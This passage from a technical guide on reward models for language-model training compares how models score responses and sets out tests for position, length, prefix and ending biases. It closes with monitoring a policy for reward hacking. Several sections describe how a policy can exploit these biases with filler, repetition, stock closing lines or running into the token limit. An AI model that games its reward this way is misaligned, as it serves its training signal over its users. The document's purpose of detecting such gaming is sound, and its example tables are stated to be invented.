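| Final position | Whatever the last hidden state encodes as good | Wrong scores after an indexing error or a missing end token | Default for whole responses and next replies |
| Final position, with targets at earlier positions | The same | Poor forecasts when the policy writes unlike the training data | Dropping weak samples early, rewards for each token |
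| Sum | Long text if scores are mostly positive, short text if negative | Filler, or stopping too soon | Candidates of equal length |
| Mean | Evenly good text | One serious flaw counts for little in a long response | Style and tone, frozen language models |
| Minimum | Text with no weak point | Nearly empty answers, no credit for corrections | Safety review, labelled steps |
| Maximum | One strong passage | Everything else can be poor | Checking that a required item appears |
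| Product of step scores | Few steps, each probably correct | Omitted steps | Proofs with step labels and consistent splitting |
| Last step | Solutions that seem likely to end well | Earlier errors go unpunished | Step labels that estimate eventual success |
| Learned weights | Passages like those that decided the training comparisons | Unstable training | Frozen language models, with several training runs |

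If more than one rule fits, the final position is a sensible starting point because standard tools support it. The table describes tendencies, though. A trained network can offset them or have biases that its rule doesn't suggest, so the only way to find out what the finished model rewards is to test it.

### Moving one flaw through the response

Each edit test compares versions of one response to the same prompt and reports the difference in score, so the prompt's offset cancels.

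A developer should first rule out padding errors and score the same texts several times in different batches. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes one evaluation that returned 0.429, 0.476 and 0.480, and attributes most of this variation to the open reward models. If an edit changes a score by less than rescoring the same text does, the change is not evidence of a bias.

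For the position test, take 200 good responses made up of independent points, such as lists of tips. Insert one false sentence near the start, then in the middle, then near the end. As a control, insert a true sentence of the same length at the same places, because any interruption may lower the score. The quantity to report is the fall at each place, meaning the score with the true sentence minus the score with the false one. These average results for a final-position model are invented:

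| Place | No insertion | True sentence | False sentence | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Middle | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| End | 2.2 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 1.5 |

The mistake lowers the score five times as much at the end as at the start. If chosen and rejected responses in held-out pairs differ by 1.2 on average, the falls of 0.3, 0.6 and 1.5 are 0.25, 0.5 and 1.25 times that gap. Expressing them this way allows comparison with reward models on other scales. In best-of-n selection, a response with the mistake at the start would beat an otherwise equal correct one if its closing paragraph added 0.4 more to the score. Without the control, the falls would be 0.4, 0.8 and 2.0, each a third too large.

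If the difference between the end fall and the start fall has a standard deviation of 1.5 across responses, the mean difference over 200 responses has a standard error of 0.11. The observed mean difference of 1.2 is far too large to be noise.

If the same flaw lowers the score equally wherever it appears in a response, its position doesn't matter. With a model trained on a mean, these equal drops may all be too small, so the test should include responses of different lengths. If doubling the length halves the drop, the mean is diluting the flaw. For a fair test, the points in each response should be independent of each other, because an early error in a proof may deserve a larger penalty when later steps rely on it.

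### Does attention to earlier text fade?

Zang (2025), in *Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation*, argues that final-position reward models neglect early text. Zang trained one on the HH data and divided each test sequence, including the prompt, into ten equal stages. Cumulative attention grew fairly steadily across the stages in sequences the model classified correctly, but jumped in the late stages in those it misclassified. When Zang masked the sequences progressively from the front, accuracy stayed stable until about 80% of the text was hidden.

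The causal mask blocks only later tokens. Zang, who calls the problem "attention hacking," mistakenly attributes it to the mask preventing interaction with preceding tokens.

Stable accuracy under masking also doesn't show that the model ignores the start of a sequence when that start is visible. Masking from the front hides the prompt first, which both responses share. If the prompt takes up 60% of a sequence, hiding the first 80% still leaves half of the response. Qi and colleagues' results with shortened responses suggest that half may often be enough to rank a pair.

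Zang's remedy trains the reward model to imitate the attention of a smaller model that has no causal mask and reads both responses together. Averaged over five rounds, GPT-4o preferred the resulting policy on 37 of 100 helpfulness prompts and a policy trained with a conventional reward model on 24. On summaries, the figures were 49 and 30. The remedy also trains the model on relations between the two responses, so the gain may not come from better attention to early text.

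Attention is an imperfect measure of influence. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) examines how a prompt loses influence as a language model's text gets longer. If attention were uniform, 100 prompt tokens would receive half of it at position 200 and 5% at position 2,000. Boosting attention to the prompt to cancel this dilution prevented the loss of influence in an untrained model and early in training. In the trained model, a uniform boost prevented only part of the loss, while boosts fitted to each attention head overshot and made the prompt's influence grow. The paper interprets this as evidence that the attention a head gives the prompt differs from the information it carries. An attention map therefore can't replace the position test, which measures the effect on the score directly.

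### Adding text and matching lengths

One way to test for a preference for filler is to insert irrelevant but harmless text before the last sentence, so that the ending stays the same. Another is to insert a copy of an earlier paragraph instead. Useful measures are the average change in score per 100 added tokens and the share of responses whose score rises, with one, two and four insertions. If repeated text raises the score, a policy can learn to repeat itself. If added text lowers the score, the reward model may penalise useful detail too, and adding text that answers part of the question would test this.

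A second length test uses existing pairs. Keep the held-out pairs whose token counts differ by less than 10%, and compare accuracy on them with accuracy on pairs where the chosen response is clearly longer or clearly shorter. If accuracy is much higher when the chosen response is longer, the model probably favours length. When too few pairs match, a regression can use all of them, as in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026):

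log[P / (1 − P)] = β₀ + β₁ · Δ.

Here P is the probability that the model scores the right candidate higher, and Δ is how many tokens longer that candidate is. The constant β₀ gives the result at equal length. On pairs of short scenarios about utilitarian judgements, β₁ was between 0.07 and 0.14 for every model, so ten extra tokens multiplied the odds by 2 to 4. This strong preference for length had almost no effect on accuracy, which was within 0.03 of its equal-length value, because the two candidates averaged 14.4 and 14.7 words.

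The correlation between score and length should be computed among responses to the same prompt. Suppose responses of 50 and 100 tokens to an easy prompt score 3.0 and 3.5, and responses of 400 and 450 tokens to a hard prompt score 1.0 and 1.5. The longer response scores higher for each prompt, but the correlation across all four responses is negative.

### Length bias without a length term

Models that use the final-position rule can still have a length bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models for this bias. Four are built on Llama 3.1 or Qwen3, and the fifth on DeBERTa, an encoder without a causal mask. For each grade-school mathematics question, they prepared a concise correct answer averaging 171 words, an incorrect one averaging 184 and a verbose correct one averaging 477. A model without length bias should prefer the correct answer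 to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or verbose.

All five models had a statistically significant gap, but its direction varied. The DeBERTa model performed at chance with answers of ordinary length, yet it usually preferred a verbose correct answer to an incorrect one. Several newer models penalised verbosity so heavily that they favoured concise wrong answers over verbose correct ones. Fein and colleagues suggest that efforts to remove length bias from the training data overcorrected. Some of the penalty may be justified if a language model introduced mistakes when it lengthened the answers.

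They then reduced the bias by editing the final hidden state. They took the difference between the average states for verbose and concise answers, scaled it to length one, and called it p. Removing that direction from a hidden state h gives

h′ = h − (p·h)p.

With a linear head, this edit changes the score by −(w·p)(p·h). For example, if w·p is 0.5 and p·h is 3 for a verbose answer and 1 for a concise one, the edit removes an advantage of 1.0 that the direction gave the verbose answer. The edit significantly reduced the gaps without lowering accuracy on concise answers. Much of the bias therefore lay along one direction in the hidden state that the rule uses.

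Useful detail should raise the score but filler shouldn't, so the aim shouldn't be to remove every link between length and score. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments that weakened the link by balancing lengths in the data or giving length its own head. Both methods lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer response.

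### Changing the opening, the ending and the end token

A few words at the start of a response can also change a reward model's score. Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, put short statements of identity in front of responses. In 98.8% of cases, their Llama 2 reward model, trained on legal advice from Reddit, preferred a response that began "I am a woman." to the same response without those words. Adding the words only to the worse response in each pair lowered the model's accuracy from 79% to about 61%.

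Those two results illustrate what to report, namely how often the prefix wins when the rest of the text is identical and how much it changes accuracy. The win rate alone can mislead, because a prefix that raised every score by 0.001 would win 100% of the time but hardly ever change the ranking of different responses.

The training data seems to be the main source of this bias. Different base models began with different preferences among the prefixes and ended with similar ones after training on the Reddit data. Models trained on Anthropic's data preferred responses without a prefix. Adding three copies of each training pair with random prefixes greatly reduced the prefixes' effect on accuracy.

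Kumar and colleagues' reward models take both responses as a single input, so the figures may not apply to models that score one response at a time. Fein and colleagues tested ordinary reward models with a different opening. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6%. But each answer was a single sentence, so the result doesn't show whether an opening has the same influence 1,000 tokens later. An auditor can test this by adding the same opening to short and long responses.

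The closing-sentence test uses a good and a poor response to the same prompt. It replaces the last sentence of each with a neutral one, then with a stock ending such as "I hope this clears everything up!" The results to report are the change in score relative to the usual gap between chosen and rejected responses, and how often the order of the pair flips when only the poor response gets the stock ending. Frequent flips mean that a pleasant ending can make a poor response outscore a good one. Responses whose last sentence contains the final answer should be handled separately, since removing that answer should lower the score.

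The end-token test scores each response in three versions: complete, without its end token, and cut off mid-sentence. It measures the average change from the complete version, the spread of that change across responses, and how often a cut-off version scores higher than the complete one. Removing the end token doesn't affect the ranking if it lowers every score by the same amount, but the ranking can change if the drop varies widely across responses.

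A reward model that takes its score from the final position will probably give widely different scores to versions of a response cut off at different points. If it does, the pipeline needs a separate rule for cut-off responses. A model trained on the mean of its per-token outputs should be less sensitive to the cut-off point. Under any rule, if cut-off versions often score higher than the full response, the policy can increase its reward by running into the token limit.

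### Scoring every one-token response

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, tested ten open reward models on every possible one-token response to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This was about 256,000 tokens for each model based on Gemma and 128,000 for each based on Llama 3. A Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "love", while a Llama-based model from the same developer scored "freedom" highest.

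Common words also tended to score higher. When the question used "best" instead of "greatest", this effect was significant in all ten models, but in only two after correcting for positive and negative sentiment. When the question used "worst", the same correction raised the count from seven models to eight. The evidence for a frequency bias therefore depends heavily on the question.

In describing their method, Christian and colleagues don't say at which position they read each model's score. With standard classification code, that position depends on the chat template. If the text ended at the candidate word instead of a marker that closes the assistant's turn, the loss may never have trained the scores at that position, and some of the odd rankings could be a result of this.

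Either way, the study is little help in choosing an aggregation rule, because with only one position to score, the final position, sum, mean, minimum and maximum all give the same number. The results concern what the models reward. In a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trace part of that to the base model. They trained reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings, but the Llama models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, and the Gemma models to words about relationships.

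### Why accuracy on pairs can miss a bad rule

Suppose the chosen response is longer in 60% of test pairs. One reward model ranks 90% of those pairs correctly and 65% of the others, while a second ranks 80% of both groups correctly. Both are 80% accurate overall, but training a policy on the first is more likely to reward longer answers. Overall results can also hide differences between kinds of prompt, as they did in AdaJudge's comparison of the mean and the last token.

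Fein and colleagues' DeBERTa model is a more extreme case. It performed at chance when answers were similar in length, but it would look accurate on a benchmark whose right answers were all verbose.

Accuracy also treats a margin of 0.01 the same as a margin of 5, although the size of the margin affects PPO's updates. Test pairs rarely contain the kind of text that a policy discovers by exploiting a rule. A benchmark must include 500-token stretches of filler to reveal that a sum rewards them, and empty answers to reveal the failure that Cheng and colleagues saw with the minimum.

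### What to watch while the policy trains

A team can test what a rule rewards by setting aside about 200 prompts before training and generating responses to them from every saved version of the policy. It can then track the average length, the share of responses that reach the token limit, and, to measure repetition, the share of four-word sequences that have already appeared in the same response. To measure stock endings, it can find the ten most common last sentences and record the share of responses that use one of them.

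*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) uses several other counts that are easy to add: line breaks, exclamation marks, bold markers, and the share of a response's tokens that also appear in the prompt. A rise in one of these is a reason to read samples, though it isn't necessarily a fault.

After correcting one bias, the developer should keep tracking all the biases. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that reward models rely on several correlated features, so correcting one can push the policy towards another. It also cites work in which a length penalty that always applied caused response length to collapse during reasoning training, so a sudden drop in length is as much a warning sign as an increase.

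A second reward model with a different aggregation rule provides another check. If the policy trains against a final-position model, the second could use a mean, provided it was trained on that mean. For each model, subtract the starting policy's average score and divide by the standard deviation of its scores, so that the two scales match. The following run is invented:

| Update | Training reward model | Second reward model | Average tokens | Stock endings |
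| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 210 | 4% |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 240 | 6% |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 330 | 18% |
| 300 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 480 | 41% |

By update 200, the second score has almost stopped rising, while responses have become longer and stock endings more common, so someone should compare responses from updates 100 and 200. By update 300, the two scores are moving in opposite directions. The developer should stop the run and go back to an earlier version unless people prefer the new responses.

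Two reward models will disagree to some extent from the start. Christian and colleagues used ten reward models to rank over 7,000 things, people and concepts from Wikipedia. The average rank correlation between two models (Kendall's τ) was 0.55, which means they put about 78% of item pairs in the same order. The warning sign is therefore a fall in agreement during training, rather than a particular level of agreement.

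If the second model shares the first model's base and training data, a disagreement probably comes from the rule, but the two may also share biases inherited from pretraining. A different base model can expose those biases but makes a disagreement harder to explain. A different base is better for detecting problems in general. Even then, if both models learned from data in which longer answers usually won, they may agree while the policy pads its responses, so people still need to read samples when the two scores agree.
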